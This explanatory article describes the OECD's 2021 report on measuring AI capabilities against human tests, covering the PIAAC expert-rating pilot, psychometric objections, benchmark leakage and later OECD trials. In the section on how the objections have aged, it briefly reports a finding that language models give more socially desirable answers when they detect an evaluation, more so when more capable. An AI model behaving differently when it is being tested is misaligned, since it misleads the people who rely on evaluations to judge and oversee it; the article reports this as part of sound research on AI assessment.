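# The OECD's 2021 report "AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1: Capabilities and Assessments"

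## What is the 2021 report, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1: Capabilities and Assessments* is a technical report on how to measure what artificial intelligence can do and compare it with what people can do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly high-income countries. In education, it is best known for PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. The OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation produced the report, and the OECD published it on 18 November 2021.

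The volume is the first product of the Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills (AIFS) project, which the centre launched in 2019. Stuart Elliott led the project team, and the German Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs supported the work with a grant. On 5 and 6 October 2020, the team held an online workshop. The team asked psychologists to present the taxonomies (ordered lists of human capabilities) and related tests that their branches of the field use, and asked computer scientists to present how their field evaluates machines. The contributions became most of the book's twenty chapters, which fall into four parts: two chapters of introduction, eight on human capabilities and how to test them, seven on AI and its evaluation, and three on what to do next.

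In the opening chapter, Nóra Révai, Mila Staneva and Abel Baret of the project team warn that the chapters overlap and sometimes conflict, though they regard the conflict as useful to the project. The book therefore contains no single OECD position on how to test AI. According to a notice at the front, its opinions and arguments do not necessarily reflect the official views of OECD members. The volume is also narrower than its title suggests. Révai, Staneva and Baret confine it to working out a method of measurement and leave the effects of AI on jobs and schools to a later stage.

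Two questions motivated the project: which human capabilities will be too difficult for AI and robots to reproduce over the next few decades, and what education would let most people acquire some capabilities that machines lack? The team thought that answering either question required first knowing what the machines could do, and that existing research on automation did not provide that information.

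### The trouble with forecasts of automation

Most of that research came from economists, who split occupations into tasks and asked which ones a machine could take over. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane began this work in 2003 by assuming that computers could replace people only in routine tasks, which follow steps someone can write down. Driving and translation therefore seemed safe from automation, until machine learning made progress on both. In 2017 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne asked instead what computers still could not do. They named three obstacles: perceiving and handling things in untidy surroundings, creative work, and social tasks such as negotiating.

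Many later studies borrowed from Frey and Osborne's method. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists the tasks and capabilities that each occupation requires. AI researchers read the task descriptions for 70 occupations and labelled each occupation automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then picked nine O*NET variables to represent the three obstacles to automation. One variable, "originality", measures how much an occupation requires unusual or clever solutions. They estimated how the nine variables related to the 70 labels, and used that relationship to predict a probability of automation for each of the roughly 700 occupations in the database. They combined these predictions with employment data and estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk, a well-known figure that the OECD's *Setting the stage* repeats in its review of the field.

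That calculation depends entirely on the 70 labels, and Révai, Staneva and Baret doubt that such labels are reliable enough to support it. They make five objections, some or all of which apply to most studies of this type. Raters work from vague descriptions that omit details they need; O*NET's are one line each and give little idea of how hard a task is. Raters also judge whole jobs, which mix tasks that AI can do with tasks that it cannot. Judging a whole job requires expertise in both AI and job design, and in their view no expert has both. Researchers do not report who the experts were, how they were chosen or what they specialised in. Nor do they describe the rating process fully enough for anyone else to check it.

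To deal with mixed jobs, Frey and Osborne used only the occupations about which their experts were most confident, and counted an occupation as automatable only if all its tasks were. But this leaves out the many occupations in which a machine could do much of the work but not all of it. Two later studies, both with OECD support, kept the 70 labels but estimated the risk for individual jobs instead of whole occupations. The OECD reports that one put the share of jobs prone to automation at 9% on average across 21 countries and economies, and the other at 14% across 32. The countries differ, so the comparison with Frey and Osborne's 47% is loose. Still, estimates built on the same labels differ by as much as a factor of five, so a government can learn rather little from the labels.

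### The 2016 pilot

One way to avoid vague descriptions is to show the experts an actual test question and ask whether a computer could answer it. Elliott had already tried this in 2016, using a test made for adults. *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (Elliott, 2017) reported the results, comparing computers with workers in literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers.

The test came from the OECD's Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), which runs the Survey of Adult Skills. About 250,000 people aged 16 to 65 took part in the survey's first cycle, between 2011 and 2018. The questions imitate tasks that adults do outside school. In one literacy question, which Elliott (2018) describes in a later article, the test-taker uses a web page about international telephone calls to work out when to use a particular calling code. In a harder one,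 the test-taker searches a list of books on genetically modified food for the one that criticises the arguments on both sides.

PIAAC suited the purpose because it scores questions and people on the same scale. The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* explains that a person's score, out of 500, marks the difficulty at which that person has a 67% chance of answering correctly. For literacy and numeracy, the scale is divided into Levels 1 to 5, plus a band below Level 1. An adult at Level 3 gets about two-thirds of the Level 3 questions right, more than 90% of those at Level 2, and fewer than 30% of those at Level 4. Researchers can place a computer on the scale too if they can estimate how many questions it would get right at each level.

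Eleven computer scientists supplied the estimates at a two-day meeting hosted by the Russell Sage Foundation in the United States. Their fields included language processing, reasoning, computer vision and machine learning. They first agreed to judge techniques that researchers had already demonstrated, whether or not anyone had built a product with them. They also agreed to allow for some adaptation to the test, taking several people about a year and costing no more than $1 million. Each expert then rated every question independently, answering Yes, No or Maybe, and the group discussed the ratings. Elliott took the mean rating for each question, averaged these means across questions, and compared the pattern with adults' scores.

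The experts' votes placed computers at roughly adult Level 2 in all three domains. The OECD later recounted the 2016 votes, treating a question as solvable if most experts who gave a definite answer said Yes. By that count, reported in *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*, AI could answer 71% of the literacy questions at Level 2, 48% at Level 3 and 20% at Level 4 and above. An adult in the middle of Level 2 would get about 67% of the Level 2 questions right, so the placement looks fair. The literacy result also stayed at Level 2 when Elliott dropped the questions on which experts were unsure, kept only those on which they largely agreed, or left out the experts with extreme views.

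A program could get close to the answer to the question about telephone calls by searching the page for the calling code it mentions. The question about books was harder because it contains no keyword that leads to the right book, and the experts thought that full understanding of language was beyond the techniques of 2016.

Elliott also estimated an upper bound in two ways. First, he counted a question as solvable if at least three of the eleven experts thought computers could answer it, in case a few experts knew of techniques the others had missed. Second, he used ratings from three experts, Ernest Davis, Kenneth Forbus and Art Graesser, of what computers would be able to do in 2026. Both methods put computers' literacy close to Level 3. When their ratings were counted by majority, the three experts expected AI to answer 91% of Level 3 literacy questions by 2026 and 80% of those at Level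 4 and above. For numeracy, they expected 86% and 40% at the same levels.

The numeracy forecast calls for caution because it came from Davis, Forbus and Graesser, the group's most sceptical members about numeracy. Their average ratings of what computers could do in 2016 were 19%, 51% and 21%, while two of their colleagues, Jim Spohrer and Jerry Hobbs, gave 91% and 98%. As a result, the three experts' forecast for the hardest numeracy questions in 2026 was lower than the full group's rating for 2016. This apparent decline mostly reflects who made the forecast. The numeracy placement as a whole also calls for caution, because averaging ratings as far apart as 19% and 98% hides the disagreement. In addition, about half of the numeracy questions and 40% of the literacy questions drew three or more answers of Maybe or Don't know.

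Even so, the pilot met most of the five objections. The experts judged specific questions, with the text in front of them, and did not need to know how anyone's job is organised. Elliott named all the experts and described the procedure. But the results could not be applied directly to the workplace, because PIAAC questions resemble tasks that occur in many occupations but are not the actual tasks of any. Someone still has to infer what a given level of literacy means for a given job.

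### What the pilot measured, and what the foreword made of it

No AI system took the test. Elliott acknowledges this and lists the reliance on expert judgement among the limits of the exercise. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, is much less careful in his foreword to the 2021 volume. He cites the pilot as evidence that by 2017 AI had "outperformed the majority of humans" at simple work with information.

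The pilot does not support that sentence. Eleven people estimated what a team could build with a year and a million dollars, so there was no actual machine performance to compare with people's. The "majority" does not follow from the main result either. More than half of adults in OECD countries score at Level 2 or below, but those at Level 2 would do about as well as the imagined machine. Only the upper bound puts most adults clearly behind it. Elliott used that bound in an October 2017 blog post, where he wrote that current techniques were close to Level 3 in literacy and numeracy, at or above the proficiency of 89% of adults.

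The figures for workers changed in a similar way. Elliott reported that 62% of workers used the three capabilities daily at a proficiency that computers were "close to reproducing", that 13% used them daily at a higher proficiency, and that the other 25% did not use them daily. The OECD's *The Future of Skills* (2018), a note for the G20 group of large economies, estimated that about 30% of the workforce was at or below the level of computers in 2016 and projected that the share would reach 60% to 70% by 2026. The majority was therefore a projection. The foreword's sentence also omits two of Elliott's cautions, that most jobs need capabilities PIAAC does not test and that new techniques often take a decade or more to spread through an economy, if they spread at all.

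The team acknowledged two further weaknesses, both of which remained problems for the project for years. One is overfitting, which means doing well on a test without having the wider capability it is meant to show. Engineers can often train a system to answer a given set of questions, but it may then fail on slightly different ones. This is less of a worry with people, because an adult who can find a fact on one web page can usually find one on another.

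The other weakness is that a question can test different abilities in a person and a machine. One PIAAC numeracy question shows a picture of packaged bottles and asks how many there are. Nearly every adult finds this easy, and the counting itself is easy for a computer too. Yet the experts gave this question the lowest rating of all, because the packaging hides many of the bottles and the computer vision of the time could not recognise them. The rating therefore reflected the limits of computer vision rather than numeracy. One of the main disputes at the 2020 workshop was whether such cases are rare accidents or a reason to give up human tests altogether.

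### A "PISA for AI"

Révai, Staneva and Baret judged the pilot promising enough to extend from three capabilities to the full range that people use at work and in daily life. They set three standards for the new measures. A measure has to be valid, meaning that it assesses the AI capability it is supposed to assess and does not mislead. The bottles question fails this standard. A measure also has to be reliable, which for them means that it is consistent over time, uses recognised experts, follows a process that others can reproduce, and deals openly with the experts' disagreements. Finally, it has to be meaningful to policy makers who know little about AI. That requires wide coverage and a simple comparison with people, so that an education minister could see what the results imply.

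The third standard conflicts with the other two. Ministers can most easily understand a comparison based on a test that people already take, but such tests are especially prone to overfitting and to hidden differences between people and machines.

Schleicher called the goal a "PISA for AI". The OECD already used PISA to connect schooling with what students can do, and PIAAC to connect what adults can do with their work. A third programme, repeated at regular intervals like the other two, would show which of those capabilities machines had also acquired.

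The plan covered six years, beginning with planning in 2019. After the workshop in October 2020, the team would try out different kinds of assessment in 2021 and carry out a first systematic assessment of all the capabilities in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 it would analyse what the results meant for work and education, and the project would end with a proposal for updating the assessments regularly. The purpose of the 2021 volume was to choose the taxonomy of capabilities and the set of tests that the team needed before it could begin this work.

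## Can tests made for people measure what AI can do?

The project team could draw on more than a century of work in psychology for a taxonomy and tests. In chapter 3 of the OECD volume, Patrick Kyllonen of the Educational Testing Service, an American test developer, reviewed this work and thought much of it could be used for machines, but several of the computer scientists disagreed.

### The psychologists' map of human abilities

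Kyllonen focused on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which arranges cognitive abilities on three levels. The top level is a general factor that affects performance on every cognitive test. The middle level has about ten broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned, mostly in words) and visual processing. The bottom level has about 80 narrow abilities. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common test of fluid reasoning, the test-taker works out the rule behind an arrangement of shapes. In a test of visual processing, the test-taker imagines painting a wooden block red, cutting it into 27 equal cubes and counting those with exactly one red face.

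The model rests on a regularity that Charles Spearman noticed in 1904: people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. In PISA, for example, scores in different subjects correlate at 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. Factor analysis explains such correlations by hidden variables that the tests share. In the simplest version, a person's score on test *i* is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

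Here ξ is the person's level of the hidden ability, α reflects how easy the test is, and ε is everything else that affects the score. The "loading" λ is the strength of the link between ability and score. If scores and ability are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so two tests with loadings of 0.9 correlate at 0.81. The analyst estimates the loadings from the correlations, and adds more hidden abilities, or "factors", if one cannot explain the pattern. The factors also correlate with each other, and analysing those correlations produces the higher levels. John Carroll did this for 460 sets of test results and published his three-level model in 1993. Other psychologists later merged it with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn.

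The model appealed to the OECD because it offered a list of capabilities with a scientific basis and existing tests for each. O*NET already rates more than 950 occupations on 52 abilities, and its cognitive abilities largely match those in the model. Kyllonen recommended assessing machines on the model's broad abilities and adding two that it lacks, emotional intelligence and collaboration. He thought processing speed was less useful to assess, because speed tests are usually just easy tests with a time limit.

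Factor analysis relies on differences between people, a limit that matters more when testing machines than when testing people. Every healthy adult knows that a cup still exists when someone puts it in a cupboard, so this knowledge produces no differences in score and does not appear in the model. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, adds in chapter 11 that two quite different abilities can appear as one factor merely because they go together in humans. They may not go together in a machine.

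### Why a human score may mislead

Hernández-Orallo gives six reasons against using human tests on AI. The most fundamental is that test designers calibrate their instruments on a particular population, and the tests lack "measurement invariance" outside it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal condition:

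$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

F is the distribution of answers X among test-takers whose true ability is y, and g is the group they belong to. The condition holds if people of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whatever their group. A wordy mathematics problem fails it if pupils reading in their second language do worse than pupils who are equally good at mathematics but reading in their first. Researchers can check the condition by estimating α and λ separately for each group and comparing them. Sühr and colleagues compare a machine's score without such a check to the reading from a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a zero would not mean what it means for a person.

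Hernández-Orallo's other reasons concern differences between people and machines that a test score doesn't show. A person is a whole agent with a body, while many AI systems are components, such as a module that labels images. One person can do many different things, but when researchers said that AI could do A and B, they usually meant that one system did A and another did B. Developers can also build a system for a particular test. In chapter 9, Britta Rüschoff of Germany's FOM University of Applied Sciences points out that we would call it cheating if a person memorised the answers to an intelligence test, yet AI systems learn through repeated exposure to a type of question. Machines also have capabilities that people lack and that no human test covers. Finally, a machine's score may depend on resources that people don't use, such as huge amounts of data and computing, or the hidden labour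 of people who labelled its training examples.

His evidence was the history of IQ tests in AI. Whenever researchers took up a type of IQ problem, someone eventually built a system that excelled at it but could do nothing else.

Ernest Davis, one of the raters in the 2016 pilot, reached a similar conclusion in chapter 12 from the way AI systems fail. He drew four consequences for testing:

- People and machines find different things difficult, so the grading of questions from easy to hard breaks down. A program might explain what happens to the particles in a melting block of iron, a question from a New York school exam, but be at a loss when asked whether a watermelon can be folded.
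- Changes that no person would notice can make a program fail. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, floundered on one test because of a stray blank space at the end of a line.
- Human tests leave out whatever every candidate is sure to have, such as common sense. They also give no credit for saying "I don't know", although a worker who cannot recognise the limits of their knowledge is dangerous.
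- Programs sometimes make grotesque errors, which may be too rare to appear in a controlled test and still cause a disaster in use. One self-driving car took a truck for a billboard above the road, and the crash was fatal.

Davis's best example of a misleading score comes from SNLI, a collection of paired English sentences. For each pair, a program has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or could be either true or false. To make the pairs, researchers gave crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) the first sentence and had them write a second one of each kind. For example, one first sentence describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. Workers wrote that there are at least three people on the dock, which follows; that she is selling the sticks to provide for her family, which could be true or false; and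 that she is not taking money for them, which contradicts the first sentence.

Programs trained on such pairs scored well, and researchers saw this as progress towards understanding the logic of a text. Then in 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues found that a program could sort the pairs with fair accuracy from the second sentence alone, because the crowd workers who wrote those sentences had fallen into habits. They often left out details of gender or number when writing a sentence that followed from the first. They added a motive to make a sentence uncertain, and a negation to make it a contradiction. A program that had learned to link "not" with contradiction therefore didn't need to read the first sentence.

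Researchers usually guard against this by dividing a dataset at random, training the program on one part and testing it on the other. That did not help here because the workers' habits appeared in both parts. Sentences from a different source would have exposed the trick, and so would a trial run with the first sentences removed. But SNLI was written for machines, so abandoning human tests would not have prevented the problem.

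### What the contributors proposed instead

Hernández-Orallo still wanted to compare people with machines, but on a different list of abilities. He and Karina Vold had combined categories from human psychology, animal research and AI into 14: memory, sensorimotor interaction, visual processing, auditory processing, attention and search, planning, comprehension and expression, communication, emotion and self-control, navigation, learning and abstraction, quantitative and logical reasoning, modelling other minds, and judging one's own reliability. They listed two abilities separately if some system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one and fail at the other, even if the two correlate among humans.

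He also called for scales that do not depend on a human population. Nobody can sensibly average 90% on an image-recognition test, 72% on a language test and 570 points in Pac-Man. Converting each result to a human percentile would put them all on a common scale, but that scale would depend on how much people vary. On a test where people's scores hardly differ, a tiny improvement would move a machine ahead of nearly everyone.

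*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026), which Hernández-Orallo also worked on, compares the kind of scale needed to height in metres: an athlete who can clear two metres will fail at three, whoever else is competing. The team wrote rules for rating, from 0 to 5, how much of each of 18 capabilities a test question requires. A language model applied the rules to existing benchmarks, and the team used the results to profile six AI systems. But they set the levels partly by guessing how many people would reach them, with most adults meeting level 1 and only a small minority level 5. Five years after Hernández-Orallo's call, his own group had reduced the scales' dependence on the human population but not removed it.

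Phillip Ackerman, a psychologist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to test occupational knowledge and skill rather than broad abilities. A score on Raven's matrices does not show whether someone can do plumbing or carpentry. In the First World War, "trade tests" identified people who already had the skills of a mechanic, a cook or a barber, and the most successful ones required candidates to do the work. Ackerman distinguishes knowing that something is so from knowing how to do it. For example, someone may be able to write out a Beethoven sonata from memory without being able to play it.

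Germany tests its apprentices on both practical and written work. Rüschoff describes an exam that advanced manufacturing technicians took in the summer of 2017, all of it about one machine, a disk separator. Candidates had six and a half hours to build a working module from a description and technical drawings, while examiners questioned them about their work. They also took a 90-minute written test on the same drawings, with 23 multiple-choice and eight short-answer questions, which counted for half the final grade.

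If a robot built that module, nobody would have to infer a hidden ability from its score, because the task is part of the job. Training a machine for the exam would also train it for the work. But Rüschoff concedes that success at one task reveals little about performance on any other. Hernández-Orallo objected to testing by task for this reason, pointing out that computers surpassed the best chess players in the late 1990s but needed about 20 more years to do the same at Go. Davis's first consequence also applies to the written paper. In one question, candidates must pick out the side view of the disk separator, and Davis suspected that drawing the view might be easier for a computer than recognising it.

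Ackerman saw two more practical problems. Licensing exams separate the competent from the incompetent but hardly distinguish among those who pass, so they cannot show whether a machine is merely adequate or better than an expert. Testers also have to decide which tools people and machines may use. Dentists need X-rays to do their job properly, but a machine with access to outside databases may have an advantage that the exam was not designed to account for.

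Neither approach deals with the common sense that people taking human tests are assumed to have. In chapter 17, Lucy Cheke, Marta Halina and Matthew Crosby of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge turned to tests for animals and young children, because psychologists do not assume that either group has common sense. A cat that sees a mouse run into a tunnel may wait at the entrance or go round to the other end, because it knows the mouse is still there. At around 12 months, children start searching for things that have gone out of sight. A household robot without this ability could not look for a hearing aid that had fallen behind a chair.

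Crosby and colleagues had already built such tests into the Animal-AI Testbed, a simulated arena with realistic physics. An AI agent first explores the arena and learns how its objects behave, then faces 300 tasks it has not trained on, such as finding its way through a maze, retrieving a reward that has moved out of sight or using a tool to reach a reward. By 2021 the best agents could track their own position and showed the beginnings of a mental map, but they had not mastered tasks involving hidden objects or tools. Keeping the tasks out of training makes it harder to pass by practice alone, though Hernández-Orallo warned that developers would start to fit their systems to these tests too if the tests became popular.

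Most AI researchers relied on competitions and benchmarks rather than human or animal tests. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds reviewed competitions and benchmarks in chapter 14. He credits competitions with drawing people to a problem and having an outsider set the task. But once the organisers publish their criteria, entrants tend to make small improvements on those criteria instead of building more general systems.

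The Winograd Schema Challenge is his main example. In the sentences that inspired it, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. The verb determines who "they" are, and the designers believed that a program would need knowledge of the world to work this out. At the first competition, in 2016, no program did well enough to reach the second round. Within a few years, language models were answering about 90% correctly, helped by statistical patterns that the designers had tried to exclude. Researchers wrote a much larger replacement, Winogrande, and new models soon did well on that too. Hernández-Orallo called this cycle "challenge-solve-and-replace", a term he borrowed from the linguist David Schlangen.

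### How the objections have aged

Some of the arguments against using human tests are out of date. One relies on mistakes made by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Another assumes that different AI systems do different tasks, which also soon became outdated. OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on tests for university, graduate school and law school alongside the distribution of human scores, and Sühr and colleagues note similar tables for Llama 3 and Claude 3. In each case, a single model was tested on the whole range of exams.

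Researchers can now also check measurement invariance, which is whether a test measures the same thing in different groups, by comparing language models' answers with those of a human sample. The results so far are poor. Florian Dorner and colleagues gave three models a standard personality questionnaire in 2023, and the models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports in its review that their answers also failed to group into the five traits the questionnaire measures in people. It also cites a finding that models give more socially desirable answers when they detect an evaluation, and that more capable models do so more. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on sexism, racism and morality. The scores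 did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and sometimes pointed the opposite way.

These are tests of personality and attitudes, which have no right answers. Numeracy problems do have right answers, and a model that reaches one has solved the problem even if its errors follow an odd pattern. The findings are therefore a good reason not to infer human traits from a machine's score, but a weaker reason not to give machines a mathematics test.

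The lasting concerns about tests of capability are wording and leakage. Sühr and colleagues cite evidence that reordering the answers in a multiple-choice benchmark can change a model's result. Leakage occurs when a model trains on text that includes the test questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, call it pervasive, and Prunty and colleagues consider psychologists' tests especially vulnerable because they are short and probably already in the training data. Esposito and Zhang's examples involve GPT-4 and Llama 2, so they show that leakage inflates scores, but not how much it inflates those of the latest models.

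Davis's point about abilities that tests take for granted has held up best. Prunty and colleagues still describe AI in 2026 as uneven in ways that are hard to anticipate. Language models contain far more factual knowledge than any person, yet systems that otherwise seem highly capable remain unreliable at perceiving and acting in cluttered, natural surroundings. An employer can assume that a person with a good exam result will cope with a cluttered room, but can't assume this of a machine with the same result.

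### Humanity's Last Exam

Benchmarks have continued to lose their usefulness as AI improves. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam to test reasoning across many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools.

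The speed fits the cycle that Hernández-Orallo described. His explanation for it is another matter. He held that systems commonly reach superhuman scores on a benchmark without having the capability behind it, and a higher score cannot by itself show whether that happened here. Esposito and Zhang offer a formula that separates the possibilities. The power of a question to tell the best models apart is

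$$d = \phi(\theta - c)(1 - z)$$

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ is largest when difficulty and capability are equal. A question therefore loses its value if z rises, which is the failure Hernández-Orallo had in mind. It also loses its value if c climbs well past θ, and then the models have really improved. Scores go up either way. Fresh questions of the same difficulty would distinguish the two, because a score that depended on leaked answers would fall.

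Both causes mean that a "PISA for AI", repeated at regular intervals, would have the continuing expense of new questions. Few experts can write questions that are still hard for the best models, and Esposito and Zhang expect the cost to rise at an accelerating rate as models improve. They recommend that a publicly funded, independent body keep renewing a protected stock of questions and publish its procedures instead of the questions.

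## How did the report propose to measure AI, and what happened when the OECD tried?

Before the 2020 workshop, the project team hoped to find one taxonomy of capabilities with a matching set of tests, which seemed realistic because psychology had several candidates. In the OECD volume's closing chapter, Stuart Elliott explains that the experts changed the team's mind. He concludes that the project should combine several kinds of tests, because each kind had gaps that another could fill.

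### Two dimensions instead of one taxonomy

Elliott sorts tests in two ways. The first is by whether they come from research on people or research on what AI still lacks. Human tests alone would not be enough, because they don't measure abilities that people are assumed to have but a machine may lack, such as common sense.

He also separates tests of a single capability from tests of a whole task. Here he follows Guillaume Avrin of the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), a French measurement institute that had been evaluating AI systems since 2008. In chapter 15, Avrin describes a robot that has to find and fetch an object. It must work out where it is, map its surroundings, avoid obstacles, recognise the object and grasp it. A "functionality benchmark" tests one of these abilities, which may be useless by itself, because a robot that only knows its own position cannot fetch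 anything. A "task benchmark" tests whether the robot brings back the object.

Avrin wanted both kinds of test because neither is enough alone. If the robot returns empty-handed, the task benchmark records a failure but does not show which component caused it. Testing the components separately can locate the fault, but a robot with only good components may still perform badly because they work poorly together.

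Elliott could point to established taxonomies for human capabilities and real-world tasks, but his framework is clearly weak on the capabilities that AI lacked, for which he had only a list of special cases. In chapter 2, for instance, Kenneth Forbus mentions learning from a single example and remembering one's own experiences. Elliott concedes that the computer scientists' many suggestions do not add up to an integrated framework.

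He illustrates the approach with four language tests from other chapters. A vocabulary test isolates one human capability. A Winograd question isolates the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, which was difficult for AI when researchers designed the test. A PISA reading task mixes several capabilities, because the student reads a passage, reasons about it and writes an answer. The German technicians' exam mixes the most, because candidates have to discuss their practical work with examiners while they do it.

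A machine might get every word right on the vocabulary test and still be unable to tell an examiner why it had fitted a part in a certain way, so the pattern of passes and failures would be more informative than any single score. But Elliott does not explain how to combine four such results into one rating for language. The Winograd questions could also reveal little more by 2021, since language models already answered most of them correctly.

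### Rules for asking experts

The team planned to begin with expert judgement, as in the 2016 pilot. Small groups of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would describe how AI would do on each kind of test. In chapter 19, Eva Baker of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Harold O'Neil of the University of Southern California set out rules for these ratings, drawing on long experience with marking open-ended exams.

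The report proposed that one group of experts check that the tasks were worth using, and that a separate group of AI specialists judge how well a machine could do them. Raters would train on practice examples and then have to qualify. Some would fail, so the project should train more people than it needed. Each rater would give an overall rating on a scale such as 1 to 6, rather than a yes or no, and then rate a few elements of the task, such as how clear its wording was. The project would record their reasons. The scoring guide should be short, because long ones tire raters and make them agree less.

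Baker and O'Neil also proposed three checks on agreement. A rater's scores should match a set of reference ratings. The same rater should give a task a similar score when it comes up again. Raters should also agree with one another, though Baker and O'Neil thought this mattered less in practice. If agreement was low, a leader could go back over the reference cases, but raters could not discuss their scores and then change them. Baker and O'Neil warned that this would produce a socially defined rating, specific to that group.

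The number of occupations made it hard to assess AI on all of them. In chapter 10, David Dorsey and Scott Oppler of the Human Resources Research Organization counted nearly 1,000 occupations in O*NET. A typical professional exam has about 160 questions, so covering every occupation would take some 160,000 judgements, and a judgement about a question for plumbers reveals little about nursing. They proposed picking one occupation from each of O*NET's 16 career clusters, which would reduce the number of judgements to 2,560.

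Computer scientists, work psychologists and people who do the jobs would then rate each chosen occupation at several levels of detail, from single exam questions to broad activities that many occupations share. If the broad ratings led to the same conclusions as the detailed ones, the project could apply them to occupations outside the sample. If not, experts would have to go through the exam for every occupation of interest. Dorsey and Oppler added that experts can agree and still be wrong, so they wanted the sample to include occupations in which machines were already at work, to allow the ratings to be compared with what the machines did.

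Art Graesser, one of the raters in the pilot, asked in chapter 18 whether human performance was the right standard. People consistently fail at some simple inferences. For example, many people who are told that Y is true whenever X is, and that Y is false, do not conclude that X is false, so a machine that matched people would make the same mistake. Graesser suggested comparing both with an ideal. Specialists would write down what a successful answer contains, and analysts would look for the total score above which someone can do the job in practice. He admitted that a perfect ideal may be an illusion. Existing models of ideal performance accurately predict simple, well-practised actions, but not tasks that require higher-order reasoning. Elliott left the question open, and the trials that followed used tests made for people.

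### Repeating the PIAAC exercise

In December 2021, eleven computer scientists rated AI on the PIAAC literacy and numeracy questions that the pilot had used five years earlier. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) describes the procedure. The experts received the questions a week ahead and had two weeks to complete an online survey. For each question they stated how confident they were that AI could answer it (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) and explained why. They then met online for four hours to discuss the questions on which they differed most.

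In 2016, most experts thought AI could answer 55% of the literacy questions. In the repeat, published as *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (OECD, 2023), the share was 80%. The increase fits the advances made in between, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. The new result put AI at about the level of an adult at Level 3 of PIAAC's five levels. According to the OECD, this equals or exceeds the literacy of 90% of adults, but that figure includes both the 54% who score below Level 3 and the 35% who are at Level 3.

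The experts judged that AI could answer about two-thirds of the numeracy questions. Compared with 2016, the share they judged solvable had fallen by 16 percentage points at Level 3 and by 35 points at Level 4 and above, though no one believed that AI had actually become worse at numeracy. Five of the eleven experts had rated AI negatively on almost every question, while four had rated it positively on most. A single vote often decided whether a question counted as solvable.

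The two camps had imagined different systems. Numeracy questions use tables, maps, graphs and photographs as well as text. Some experts imagined a separate narrow program for each type of question, which they thought was feasible. Others imagined a single system that could answer every type, including similar questions that were not on the test, which they thought was not yet feasible. The instructions specified a single system, but not everyone followed them.

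The experts disagreed most in this round of numeracy, but they also expressed the most certainty in it. More than a fifth of them gave uncertain answers on only 18% of the questions, compared with between 39% and 54% in most of the project's trials.

The team tried again in September 2022 with four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI. This time it gave them a description of what the test was meant to measure, with nine sample questions, and asked them to outline one system that could handle the whole test. The team also dropped the pilot's $1 million limit for adapting existing techniques, which experts had considered too low, and told the specialists to imagine a major commercial project instead.

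The specialists' average ratings still differed widely, but the standard deviation fell from 35 percentage points to 24, compared with 15 to 17 in literacy and science. Their discussion showed that they hardly disagreed about the facts. Those who gave high ratings reasoned that a year's engineering would be enough to build the system. The one who gave the lowest ratings was judging existing systems, and agreed that they would probably succeed within a year.

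In the repeat study, the experts used a graded scale and gave reasons, as Baker and O'Neil had advised. But they could also revise their scores after the discussion, which Baker and O'Neil had ruled out. The analysts then reduced the five grades to Yes, Maybe and No to compare the results with those of 2016. Banning revisions would not have solved the main problem, which was that the experts were rating different machines. Only the discussion revealed this. From the scores alone, the experts would have seemed to disagree about AI.

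### School science and work tasks

The project's next trial, in June 2022, used 20 published science questions from PISA. Twelve experts who already knew the project rated them first. The team then tried a larger group whose members would not talk to one another, hoping that individual errors would cancel out and that no forceful personality could sway the rest. It contacted 189 computer scientists, of whom 63 expressed interest and 33 completed the survey. Payment strongly influenced who took part.

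The familiar experts were on average 78% confident that AI could solve the easy questions, 62% for the medium ones and 56% for the hard ones. The larger group's figures were 73%, 53% and 45%. (These figures are average confidence rather than shares of questions solved, so they can't be compared directly with the 80% for literacy.) The OECD considered the two groups' results similar and decided that a large panel was not worth the trouble and expense.

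Whole tasks from working life were harder to rate. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes two trials with 13 tasks from German and American exams. The tasks covered six occupations, far fewer than the 16 Dorsey and Oppler had proposed. Examples in Staneva's *Overview* include a nurse moving a paralysed patient, a product designer creating a new container lid, and an administrative assistant summarising a set of emails.

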